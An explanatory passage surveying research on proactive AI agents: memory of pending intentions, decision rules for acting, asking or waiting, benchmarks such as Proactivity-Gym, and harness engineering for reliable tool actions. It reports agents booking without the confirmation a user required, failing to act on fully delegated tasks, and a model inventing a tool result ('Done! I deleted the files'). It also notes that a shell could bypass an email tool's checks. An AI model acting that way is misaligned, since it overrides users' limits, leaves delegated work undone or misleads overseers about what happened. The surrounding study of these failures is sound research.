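In their example, a user asks the assistant to schedule a project review for ten the next morning. Once it has done so, ProAct generates candidate needs, such as slides for the review, a summary of risks and an agenda. Gaps in its own memory can also become candidates, so here it might add a search for the definitions of some project metrics. It drops predictions with a confidence below 0.6 and gives the others a score out of 100:

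$$S = 0.25\,(r + g + v + \tau),$$

where $r$ stands for relevance to the user, $g$ for how much the system still lacks, $v$ for what the work would add to its memory, and $\tau$ for timeliness. The slides receive 95, 80, 90 and 95, which average 90. The threshold for doing the work is 60.

Hu and colleagues tested the system in 200 fictional scenarios with a simulated user. Conversations took an average of 6.9 turns to cover all the essential needs, compared with 8.1 with an assistant that only answered questions. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. A third version did background research without predicting needs. It used about 70,000 extra tokens per scenario but saved less than 1% of the turns, so the benefit came from directing the research at predicted needs.

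The test favours prediction, however. The designers built predictable chains of needs into the scenarios, and the simulated user skips a question once the assistant has covered it, so a correct prediction almost guarantees a shorter conversation. Even so, ProAct anticipated only 703 of the 1,572 predictable needs, or 45%.

The agent's perception limits which needs it can infer. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that might, for instance, show the next departure as the wearer approaches a bus stop. When they reduced how often such a system checked the camera, it missed more moments when the wearer needed help, especially when the wearer was moving.

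### Keeping an aim until its moment

Sometimes an agent has an aim before it can act on it. Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something later prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for agents, called PRO-MEMORY. In one example, a user wants some slides shared once they are approved. A later discussion of revisions is about the same slides, but sending them then would be too early. The agent should wait for the approval notice, which may arrive without anyone repeating the request.

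PRO-MEMORY stores each pending intention as a record with five parts:

$$m = \langle \text{id},\, g,\, c,\, \omega,\, P \rangle.$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $c$ is the condition for acting, if there is one. $\omega$ marks the aim as one-time or recurring, and $P$ points to the messages or events that support the intention. The agent chooses an action when the time comes rather than storing one in the record, because the situation and the available tools may have changed.

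When something new happens, the model checks up to eight intentions that the event might affect. For each one, it compares the older evidence with the new event and decides whether to act, look up a missing fact or wait. It can also conclude that somebody has already met the goal or that the user has withdrawn it. After the agent acts on a one-time intention, the system deletes the record so that the same cue can't trigger it again.

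Ordinary memory retrieval lacks these steps. In one test case, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two other memory systems retrieved the intention when related events came up and proposed the call too early. After a cancellation, one of them proposed the call again, while PRO-MEMORY dropped it.

Bei and colleagues tested the memory system PRO-MEMORY on two benchmarks. PM-Bench tests delayed tasks over seven simulated days with 80 decision points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY reached an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the best competing memory system and 0.52 with no memory. It still missed about a quarter of the scheduled tasks, and its false-alarm rate of 0.10 amounts to eight unwanted actions in the simulated week. ProactiveBench tests unrequested help during coding and writing. PRO-MEMORY scored 0.74 on it with the same model, but the automatic judge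 rejected 39% of its proposals.

PRO-MEMORY's lead over other systems may be partly due to extra feedback from the evaluator, which it learned from after each simulated day in the runs with Claude models. In the PM-Bench runs with GPT-4o, it did not get this feedback and beat its nearest competitor by less than one point out of 100. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its stored intentions at each new event, scores fell by only about two points. Replacing the evidence linked to each intention with the most recent evidence lowered scores by 8.5 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

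The same kind of memory can also have opposite effects on two models. A standard retrieval system raised GPT-4o's score on ProactiveBench from 0.56 to 0.75 but lowered Haiku's from 0.51 to 0.36. A model's proposals thus depend on how its training leads it to use a memory, as well as on what the memory contains.

The user asked for the slides to be shared, so sharing them isn't strictly an initiative. But PRO-MEMORY also stores goals that the model infers from a user's apparent needs. A week later, the two kinds of goal can look the same in the list of pending intentions, and only the links to the supporting evidence show whether anybody asked.

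### Whether the initiative is the agent's own

Much of this evidence supports the view that an agent's initiatives reflect what people have put into it. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for his results. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) is similarly cautious about agents that set their own tasks, saying "it appears they are choosing their own goals".

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. The researchers removed the line "You have no independent goals" from the original system prompt, told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled "Assistant" and "User" in the transcripts as "Self" and "Other". The agents then sent many more messages that weren't replies to anyone. If deleting a sentence and changing a few labels can produce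 spontaneity, it seems odd to credit the agent with it. However, the researchers changed other things during the run, and they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new framing.

Their agents also took ideas from outside. One agent, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment, so the game was closer to a favour than to the agent's own initiative.

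A prompt alone can't explain why models respond to it differently. Szeider gave six models the same prompt, and three of them each followed a single pattern in every run. Randomly shuffling the 18 pattern labels among the models would make three or more of them this uniform only about 1% of the time. His settings allowed very little randomness in the models' choice of words, which could also make repeated runs alike, but Grok followed a different pattern each time even with the least randomness possible.

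Kozachek and Srivastava have more data, with 180 open-ended runs per model and more randomness. The share of runs in which a model produced something ranged from 0% to 90%, and it varied more between models than between prompts. The models also ranked similarly with the public-service files and in the nearly empty sandbox, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order.

These differences are real, but some of them hardly amount to aims. Apertus-8B, the model at 90%, wrote only generic filler in about half its runs, so its habit of creating files is a stable trait but not much of a purpose. The exact rates also varied with the wording of the prompt and between repeated runs.

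Agents that run on the same model share the tendencies it acquired in training, so finding what is particular to one agent requires comparing agents that share a model. In OpenLife, sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet sami mostly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues also found that what the six agents wrote on their own grew more distinct between early April and mid-May. Memory is the most likely cause, since each agent accumulated its own history and rewrote the files that described who it was. However, the researchers were changing the system throughout, and the agents remained hard to tell apart in group chat.

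An initiative shaped by training can still be the agent's own, just as people's interests can be their own even though parents and teachers shaped them. What agents write about their own curiosity is poor evidence either way. When Szeider had the six models rate the 18 histories on a ten-point scale of conscious experience, the same history could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

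The earlier test for wake-up prompts, whether a reader could have predicted the action, is more useful here. Someone who had read only Szeider's prompt could have predicted exploration and probably some self-reflection. If they also knew that the model was o3, they could have guessed that it would start a project. To predict the negative pheromone, they would have needed the agent's notes from the earlier cycles. Nobody requested that idea, and neither the prompt nor the model's general habits would have led a reader to expect it, so in this limited sense it was the agent's own. None of these experiments can show whether the agent wanted anything.

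## How the agent decides to act, ask or wait

An agent that finds an unsent invoice can send it, ask the user first, or wait. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want it sent and how much harm a mistake would do. Researchers had a rule for such choices in the 1990s. Current agents rarely calculate anything like it, but it shows what a good decision has to take into account.

### Weighing benefit against harm

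*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) examines how to combine automatic help with direct control by the user. Its example is LookOut, an assistant that found dates and events in emails and offered to add them to the calendar. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls the paper the foundational framework for proactive systems.

Such an assistant can't be certain what the user wants. It can only estimate this from evidence, such as the wording of an email. Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, set out four outcomes, since the software either acts or doesn't, and the user either has the goal or doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action, then

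$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

$$EU(\text{wait}) = p\,u(\text{wait, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{wait, unwanted}).$$

Only the differences between acting and waiting affect the choice. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting rather than waiting when the user wants the action, and $C$ the harm of acting rather than waiting when the user doesn't. If waiting counts as zero, acting is worth $pB - (1-p)C$. Acting is therefore better than waiting when

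$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

In an invented example, sending an invoice the user wants gains 10 points, because the user gets paid sooner. Sending an unwanted one loses 40 points, because the user has to withdraw it and apologise to an editor. The threshold is $40/(40+10) = 0.8$, so the agent should send the invoice only if it is more than 80% sure the user wants it. If an unwanted invoice lost only 10 points, the threshold would be 0.5.

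### When a question is worth the interruption

The agent can also ask. In a patent filed in April 1999, Horvitz distinguishes automatic actions from suggested actions that need the user's approval.

Let $a$ be the time and attention a question takes from the user, and suppose the answer is always reliable. The agent acts and gains $B$ if the user says yes, and does nothing and avoids the harm if the user says no. Asking takes $a$ either way, so its expected value is $pB - a$.

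Asking is better than waiting when $pB > a$, which means that $p > a/B$. Acting is better than asking when the expected harm of a mistake is smaller than the cost of the question:

$$(1-p)C < a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{a}{C}.$$

If a question about the invoice costs 2 points, the lower threshold is $2/10 = 0.2$ and the upper one is $1 - 2/40 = 0.95$. The agent should wait below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.95, and act above 0.95. These are the values of the three options at several levels of confidence:

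| Probability that the user wants it | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −35 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −15 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 7.8 | 9 | Act |

Being able to ask changes the decision even for a fairly confident agent. At 0.9 confidence, sending the invoice is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still because it removes a 10% risk of losing 40 points.

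Asking can be the best choice only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires $a < BC/(B+C)$. For the invoice, this limit is 8 points. If the penalty for asking is larger than that, perhaps because the user is giving a talk, the agent chooses only between acting and waiting, with the earlier threshold of 0.8.

An agent that waits can check again the next day, when the editor may have written or the user may have sent the bill. If a day's delay would do almost no harm, waiting for such evidence can be worthwhile even when $p$ is above 0.2.

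### Where the rule goes wrong

The calculation depends on $p$ being well calibrated. If an agent is 96% sure in each of 100 cases, it should be right in about 96 of them. If it is right in only 70, it will still send all 100 invoices, because 0.96 is above the threshold, and lose an average of $0.3 \times 40 - 0.7 \times 10 = 5$ points on each. Asking would have gained an average of 5 points each.

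Good calibration may not be enough either. Kaur and colleagues argue that an agent can assign sensible probabilities to everything it considers and still overlook a possibility entirely. For example, the agent might compare the chance that the user forgot the invoice with the chance that the user sent it from another account. If the user had agreed to write the article for free, neither possibility would be relevant, and the agent could be confident but wrong to send an invoice. Acting can also hide the error, because if the publication pays, everyone will assume the agent was right to send the invoice.

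Kaur and colleagues therefore want an agent whose understanding is weak to take only actions that people can reverse. This is a sensible precaution, but theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and they don't explain how an agent could tell that its understanding is weak.

The rule also leaves out effects on other people unless somebody adds them, because $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action and $B$ is the benefit to the user. Suppose an agent proposes a mass email that would bring the user 10 points of benefit but waste a total of 12 points' worth of the recipients' time. The user may well say yes without consulting the recipients, so asking the user doesn't prevent the harm, even if the answer reliably reflects what the user wants.

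If the agent evaluates each question separately, it can miss how small interruptions add up. Suppose it has 30 ideas in a day, each with a 25% chance of being wanted. Asking about one is worth $0.25 \times 10 - 2 = 0.5$ points, so under the rule the agent asks all 30 questions. But if each question makes the next one 0.1 points more annoying, the total annoyance is 103.5 points and the expected benefit is only 75. The agent should stop after about five questions.

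A user who gets 30 questions may also start approving actions without reading the questions. If the user wrongly approves one unwanted action in ten, the agent should start asking about the invoice at about 0.43 instead of 0.2. Below that level, it should stay silent because the risk of a careless approval outweighs the benefit of asking.

### From a private thought to a message

Language-model agents usually make the decision while writing a reply. At one of OpenClaw's heartbeats, for example, the model replies with HEARTBEAT_OK or something else, and the harness doesn't request a probability. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the decision more explicit, in a system that takes part in group chats and chooses whether to speak or stay silent.

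Earlier systems often tried to predict from the transcript who would speak next. Liu and colleagues tested this on a collection of group chats. When someone had addressed a particular person, GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly about 70% of the time. When anyone could reply, it was right 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing, apparently because the transcript doesn't show who has something to say.

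Liu and colleagues then had 24 people chat in groups of three and review the transcripts to explain why they had spoken or held back. The researchers identified eight factors, of which participants mentioned relevance most often (77 times), followed by gaps in the information and the balance between speakers (33 each). They mentioned urgency least often (14 times). The Inner Thoughts framework uses these factors to score an agent's possible remarks in five stages.

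The trigger is a new message or ten seconds of silence. At the retrieval stage, the system searches the agent's memories and earlier thoughts for anything related to the latest message. A memory's score depends on how similar it is to the message, or to a one-sentence interpretation of the message, whichever similarity is higher:

$$\text{saliency} = \max(\text{sim}_{\text{text}},\, \text{sim}_{\text{meaning}}) \cdot w \cdot 0.95^{\,k}.$$

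Here $w$ is a weight the user can set for the memory, and $k$ is the number of time steps since the agent last used it. Memories that score above 0.3 go on to the next stage.

The model forms thoughts by writing a few short sentences of fewer than 15 words each. Some are quick reactions to the last message, and others draw on the retrieved memories. The system keeps them private at first and stores them for later. In one simulated chat, an agent had a thought about its morning run while the others were discussing something else, and it mentioned the run only when the conversation turned to the weather.

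In the evaluation stage, a language model rates how strongly the agent should want to express each thought, from 1 to 5. It first has to give up to two reasons for speaking and two for staying silent, because Liu and colleagues found that this made it less likely to rate thoughts too highly. The final score is an average of the possible ratings $s$, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and it rises with the number of time steps $n$ since the agent last spoke:

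$$\text{motivation} = 1.02^{\,n} \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s).$$

For example, if the model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 4 and 30% to a rating of 3, the average is 3.7. After ten steps of silence, the score rises to about 4.5. An agent with a threshold of 4 would then express a thought that it would have withheld right after speaking.

Participation, the last stage, depends on whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it expresses its highest-rated thought. If anyone may speak, the agent speaks when a thought reaches the threshold, and otherwise may still offer a quick reaction, with a probability the user can set. If it is someone else's turn, the agent interrupts only when a thought reaches a separate interruption threshold.

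### Whether people liked it

Liu and colleagues first tested the Inner Thoughts framework in simulated conversations between four AI participants. Ten people each watched five pairs of chats. In each pair, one chat used Inner Thoughts, and in the other a model predicted the next speaker and then wrote a reply to suit that speaker's persona. People preferred Inner Thoughts in 82% of the comparisons. The two systems differed in how they chose what to say as well as when to speak, so the preference can't all be due to better timing.

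In the user study, six pairs of people chatted on Slack with a bot called Swimmy. Each pair tried three versions for ten minutes each:

| Version | Threshold for speaking | Chance of a quick reaction otherwise | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop chatter | Not given in the main description | 70% | 4 of 12 |
| Active contributor | 3.59 | 20% | 6 of 12 |
| Selective participant | 4.09 | 0% | 2 of 12 |

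Seven people liked the selective version least, and several found it uninterested or too passive. Some thought the chatter talked over people, but one participant compared it to a group of excited friends. Most ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. The user study offers some evidence of how talkative people want such a bot to be, but it had no ordinary chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would prefer such a bot to one that waits for a question.

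The motivation score is also quite different from Horvitz's $p$, because it combines how welcome a remark might be, how useful it is and how long the agent has been silent into one number. None of the eight factors directly measures the harm a remark could do. That matters little in a chat about hobbies, where a bad remark wastes a few seconds, but an agent with a payment tool would need a separate estimate of the harm. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error and report that their agent sometimes missed a chance to speak or interrupted too abruptly.

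### How far to go alone

An agent that can use tools can do more than speak or stay silent. Oh and colleagues use the term "intervention depth" for how far it goes on its own. At the shallowest level, the agent prepares material without showing it to anyone or applying any changes. It can also suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. For the invoice, it could save a private draft, show the draft to the user, or send the invoice.

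These levels fit the calculation fairly well. Executing corresponds to acting, suggesting corresponds to asking, and preparing is what the agent can do while it waits. A private draft interrupts nobody and does almost no harm if it is useless, so an agent could reasonably prepare one even when it is too unsure to ask.

The right depth depends on the person and the task. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code on its own but wants to review changes to the application. If repeated errors lead the developer to start reviewing the test code too, the agent could take this as a sign that the developer trusts it less.

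Actions at the same depth can differ in how serious they are. Adding a reminder to a calendar and paying a bill without asking are both at the execute level, but the reminder is much easier to undo. Kaur and colleagues propose that designers regulate commitment, meaning how consequential and irreversible an action is. They also draw on a model of employees' initiative with a core of fixed duties, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome, and an outer boundary beyond which it becomes overreach. Employees learn where that boundary is from colleagues' reactions and from being held accountable. An agent gets little of this feedback, so someone has to tell it what the user wants or set rules that override its judgement.

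### Ten simulated lives

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, published in September 2026, to test these decisions. It has ten scenarios from work and everyday life, each covering seven to ten simulated days. A clock runs, messages arrive, and the agent's actions affect what happens later. A language model plays the user, but ordinary code decides whether the user approves a request, so the model can't grant extra permission by accident.

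Each scenario comes with three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner allows preparation within the task, and the Operator delegates certain actions completely. In one scenario, the user, Jordan, asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out from Jordan's records that the monitor also needs a £10 cable, and plan a purchase for £160. The Reviewer must approve this plan before the agent can even save it in the connected collection. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but not place the order, and the Operator allows both.

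The agent also has to decide what can wait. On Tuesday morning Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty any time in the next 30 days. The agent should review the purchase now and discuss the warranty on Sunday.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in three harnesses, in 23 combinations. Each combination went through every scenario three times with each version of the user, which makes 90 runs per combination and 2,070 in all. They scored four things:

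- Task capability covers finding the user's needs and doing the work well, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Temporal allocation is the share of runs in which the agent both dealt with the urgent task and explicitly put off the other one.
- Depth agreement is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted.
- Judged trust is an average rating from 1 to 5 by two language models that read the user's history with the agent.

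These are the results for some of the combinations, with the models' reasoning modes switched off:

| Model and harness | Task capability | Temporal allocation | Depth agreement | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
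| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Claude Code | 24.9 | 0.0% | 42.1% | 1.87 |

Larger models in the same family did better on all four measures, but how well a model did the task in a given run only weakly predicted how good its judgement was in that run. Task capability had a correlation of 0.31 with temporal allocation and 0.34 with depth agreement, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in either.

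The harness also affected decisions, even when the model stayed the same. Moving Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its temporal allocation by 21 points and lowered its depth agreement by about four.

### Too little initiative as well as too much

Agents had particular trouble deferring work. On average, they chose the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly deferred the other task in only 11%. This may be partly because an agent got no credit if it left the warranty for later without saying so. The test isn't impossible, since Opus 5 on OpenClaw deferred the second task in 65% of its runs.

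The scores for these decisions are also less certain than they look. The two judge models gave the same verdict on temporal allocation in about 90% of runs, but most verdicts were negative, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Agents picked the right urgent task in 31% of runs according to one judge and 57% according to the other.

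In the depth results, agents failed to make a valid attempt at an action in 77% of cases where the user had completely delegated it. Even Opus 5 failed in 46%. These results don't show a general tendency to overstep. An agent that asks before every purchase satisfies the Reviewer but leaves the Operator with work they meant to hand over.

More reasoning helped only partly. When Oh and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.6 Sol in Codex from none to the highest setting, task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and temporal allocation from 10.0% to 17.2%, but depth agreement rose by less than three points. The models may have needed a better understanding of what the user had delegated more than they needed more reasoning.

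The judge models' trust ratings mostly did not reflect this problem. They correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence, although it chose the right depth only about half the time. Training an agent on such ratings might reward good work but do little to discourage the agent from ignoring the user's wishes.

### How people react to an overstep

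Oh and colleagues also surveyed 30 people familiar with language models, 24 of them students and the rest professionals. Participants read logs of agents at work and imagined being the user. In one log, about a language class, the user had told the agent, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." The agent asked before booking a session on the second day, but on the fourth day it booked one without asking and reported it afterwards. The slot was free and the booking was correct.

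When agents in these logs switched from respecting the user's wishes to disregarding them, trust dropped by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the work was correct. A switch in the other direction raised trust by only 1.27 points. In a log where the agent lapsed once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the agent's last decision at 4.71.

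The average drop also includes agents that kept asking when the user had told them to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it asked twice more after the user had told it not to. But people were more forgiving of unnecessary questions when they had to weigh them against the quality of the work. They chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes but left something out and one whose work was complete but at the wrong depth. They picked the first agent 68% of the time when the user required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had delegated everything.

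The invoice calculation has no place for this loss of trust, because it assumes that a wanted action brings the full benefit whether or not the agent asked. Suppose that acting without permission costs $t$ points of trust even when the user wanted the result. Acting is then better than asking only if

$$(1-p)C + t < a.$$

With $a = 2$, a trust penalty of 2 or more means that the agent should never send the invoice without asking, even if it is certain that the user wants it sent. If the user has delegated the job, asking reduces trust, so that loss belongs in $a$, the penalty for asking. If it raises $a$ above 8, the agent should stop asking altogether.

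Timing also made a large difference. Participants would accept correct help that competed with their current work in only 27% of cases, but they would accept help prepared while they slept in 98%, even if they had to correct it the next morning. In another comparison, 64% of choices favoured overnight work even though immediate help took ten minutes to review and interfered with nothing else. One participant preferred the agent to work during the day so that they could correct it before it went too far in the wrong direction.

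An agent could therefore draft the invoice at night and save its question for the morning. If waiting reduced the penalty for asking from 2 points to 0.5, asking would be the best choice for any $p$ between 0.05 and about 0.99. However, the participants were reacting to stories, with no money or reputation at stake, and did not have to use the agent for a week.

### Questions that pay off later

Sometimes an answer also helps with later decisions. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a user wants the agent to send invoices automatically, and asking subtracts 2 points. Asking about a single invoice isn't worthwhile, since the expected gain is 1 point. If the same answer would settle ten invoices over the year, the expected gain is 10 points and asking is worthwhile.

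In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about a user's preferences so they can use the answers later. The study doesn't cover requests for permission to act. In their example, a user dislikes crowded or loud events but never says so. An agent that doesn't ask about this during an earlier task later accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the user is away.

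The researchers created 20 fictional users with a total of 284 hidden preferences. Each agent first helped a user with an average of 28 everyday tasks and could ask questions along the way. Then the user went offline, and the agent had to handle new tasks in which the right action depended on a hidden preference. The preferences went against what a helpful agent would normally do, so an agent relying on ordinary good sense tended to choose the wrong action.

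Without special instructions, eight models handled 15% to 24% of the later tasks correctly. When Wu and colleagues gave them the relevant preference, the models succeeded in 83% to 97%, so they could do the tasks but had lacked the information.

Encouraging the agents to ask questions helped little. When told in general terms that they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight models asked at most about one such question every seven sessions. Wu and colleagues then told the agents to ask one question in every session. Seven models largely complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. GPT-5.4 asked each user about 28 questions and discovered fewer than two of roughly 14 preferences. Neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap between a model's normal results and its results with the preference supplied.

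The success rate is low partly because the test is hard. The researchers wrote the everyday tasks without reference to the hidden preferences, and 28% of the preferences had no earlier task that involved the same kind of action. A question would also count as a miss if it was about something else that a real user cares about. The study still suggests that telling an agent to ask more often mainly produces more interruptions, though it doesn't show that nine out of ten questions were pointless.

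The agents were much better at using an answer once they had one. Four models learned a meaningful number of preferences when they could choose whether and when to ask, and they applied them correctly in 78% to 100% of the later tasks.

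## How a decision becomes an effect in the world

When the agent decides to send the forgotten invoice, the harness still has to turn that decision into an email, and several things can go wrong without the model receiving any sign of it.

### From tool call to result

The model starts by writing a tool call. For an invented invoice, in a simplified format, it might look like this:

```
{ "tool": "send_email",
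  "arguments": {
    "to": "accounts@magazine.example",
    "subject": "Invoice 0147",
    "body": "Please find attached my invoice for the March article.",
    "attachment": "invoice-0147.pdf" } }
```

The harness checks the call before running it. *Coding Agents Internals Series*, a set of slides on how coding agents work, lists what it should check, including whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid and whether the user has to approve the action. Models sometimes call a tool that doesn't exist, such as "git_diff" when the only tool is a shell. The harness should then return a clear error so that the model can correct itself. These checks cover only the form of the call, so a call with a valid address at the wrong magazine would pass. If the action needs approval, the harness holds the call before running it.

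Next, the harness attaches the credentials that prove the agent may use the account. Gauvin and Falcão's *Cloudflare Email Service* shows an example request to send an email, with the secret token in the header and the recipient, subject and text in the body. The model only has to supply the body, so the harness can add the token without showing it to the model.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar separation between the "brain", meaning the model and harness, and the "hands", where actions run. *The Agentic Runtime*, by aicentral, explains that this design keeps access tokens for outside tools in a vault, and the harness uses them through a proxy. Code that the model writes never has access to the tokens, so a mistake in that code can't leak them.

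The harness then runs the call and adds the result to the context:

```
{ "status": "ok", "message_id": "m-83f2" }
```

When a tool call fails, the model needs a result that shows the failure. In Anthropic's service, if the container that runs the model's code breaks down, the harness returns a tool error. Vercel's *completing the toolbox*, part of a course for developers, describes how a model can make up a result when it gets none. A developer marks a tool as needing approval but doesn't build anything to handle the approval, so the call disappears and the model reports: "Done! I deleted the files."

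The harness can also stop a command that was working. Headlong had a safety feature that killed any command that printed nothing for 30 seconds. On its first night, Audel designed experiments in which copies of itself would work on parts of a problem. Most failed because a copy prints nothing while it is thinking, and Audel spent about 40 minutes struggling with the feature. Laude has since revised it.

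### Narrow tools and general ones

The send_email tool does one thing and has fixed fields, so a harness can read the recipient's address and compare it with the user's contacts. A shell runs any command the model writes. The main argument of Anthropic's *bash tool* is a single piece of text, as in these two calls, the second of them invented:

```
{ "command": "ls -la *.py" }
{ "command": "python3 tidy.py" }
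```

One command might list some files, while another runs a script that might rename a few photos, delete a folder or send a hundred emails. To know what the script did, someone would have to read it as it was when it ran. Browser actions have the same problem, since a click at a certain position may save a draft or buy a ticket, depending on the page.

The effect of a command can also depend on what happened earlier in the shell. When the harness restarts Anthropic's bash tool, the shell loses its record of the current folder. A command to delete the folder "drafts" could then delete a different folder with that name.

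In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the tools for reading and searching files don't need permission to run inside the working folder. Shell commands normally do, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. The harness therefore has to check the text of each shell command to see whether it could change anything.

Developers still give agents a shell because models are very good at using one. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that in late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, with only a shell and a text editor. This was the best result at the time. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, an engineer says his agent completed about as many tasks after he removed every tool except a shell and a media viewer. Headlong's only tool is the shell.

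A shell suits an agent that chooses its own tasks, because its developer can't foresee which tools it will need. For the same reason, the developer can't list in advance what the agent might do. A narrow email tool is easier to supervise, but only if the agent has no other way to send email. Gauvin and Falcão print the email request as a shell command, so an agent with a shell, internet access and the token could run it and avoid every check built into send_email.

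### Whose account the agent uses

If the agent sends the invoice from the user's mailbox, the editor sees an ordinary email from the user. If the agent has its own address, the sender's name can show that it is software, as "Billing Bot" does in Cloudflare's *Email agent*. Cloudflare's function also adds the agent's name and identifier to each message's technical headers, which most people never look at, to help direct replies to the same agent.

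*Prevent duplicate replies*, documentation from Nylas, a company that sells email tools to developers, recommends giving each agent its own address and inbox, mainly to stop two agents from answering the same message. It is also easier to tell afterwards whether the agent or the user sent a message if they don't share a mailbox.

Even when a message is clearly labelled as coming from an AI, the recipient may not know whose idea it was to send it. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email he received on 8 September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on a platform called iLands. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and offered to write him a short memo about the market for a publishing tool. Kgomo couldn't tell whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had decided to do so itself, and he didn't know who would take responsibility if he replied.

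### When an email may already have gone out

Suppose the harness asks the email service to send the invoice and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The service may never have received the request, or it may have sent the email and only the reply got lost. The harness can't tell which happened. If it tries again, the editor may get two invoices, and if it doesn't, the editor may get none.

An idempotency key, also used to catch repeated incoming events, prevents the duplicate email. The harness attaches the same key, such as "invoice-0147", to every attempt, and a service that supports such keys returns the first result instead of sending the email again. The key should be based on the invoice rather than the email's text, because the model may reword the email after a timeout, and a text-based key would then make the retry look like a new message.

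The key doesn't help if the harness crashes before sending an email and leaves no record that it was going to. An outbox keeps that record. Panaversity's *outbox pattern*, from a course on building agents, defines it as a table in the same database as the agent's other data. Each row describes an action to take. For an email, the row contains the recipient, subject and text. The harness writes the row in the same transaction as any related change, so the database saves both or neither. A separate program, called the relay, sends the email.

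```
harness, in one transaction:
    mark invoice 0147 as "being sent"
    add to outbox: key "invoice-0147", recipient, text, "pending"

relay, repeat forever:
    row = next pending row
    receipt = send(row, key = row.key)
    save the receipt and mark the row "sent"
```

What should happen after a crash depends on when it occurred:

| Time of the crash | State of the outbox | What the relay should do |
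|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | No row | Nothing; the agent has to decide again |
| After the transaction, before sending | Pending | Send the email |
| After sending, before saving the receipt | Pending | Ask the service, or send again with the same key |
| After saving the receipt | Sent | Nothing |

The outbox prevents an email from being lost, but the second and third cases look identical in it, so the key is also needed to prevent the email from being sent twice.

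OpenClaw's *Message lifecycle refactor* describes a redesign of its message system, which could lose an answer if the program restarted after the model had finished it but before the harness had sent it. The harness can now save a record of the intended send beforehand and a receipt afterwards. If it crashes in between, some channels let it check whether the message exists. It may then resend the message only if the check shows that it did not go out.

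Other channels have no such check, so the harness marks the message "unknown_after_send" and may resend it only if the developers have documented that duplicates are acceptable there. OpenClaw also retries after temporary faults and rate limits, but not after a refused permission, because a retry would fail until someone changes the settings. Some of its older code still sends messages without first saving the intention to send them.

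tianpan.co's *Agent Idempotency* (2026) suggests a journal that records effects instead of intentions. An entry would state that a certain email went out at a certain time and give its identifier. After a crash, the harness reads the journal and skips the completed steps, even if the model would now choose different ones. On its own, though, the journal has no entry for an email that went out just before the crash, so the harness would send it again.

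### The tool's reply and the effect

A reply of "ok" from a tool is information about the action, and it can be wrong or incomplete. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, separate the two in their general model of an agent:

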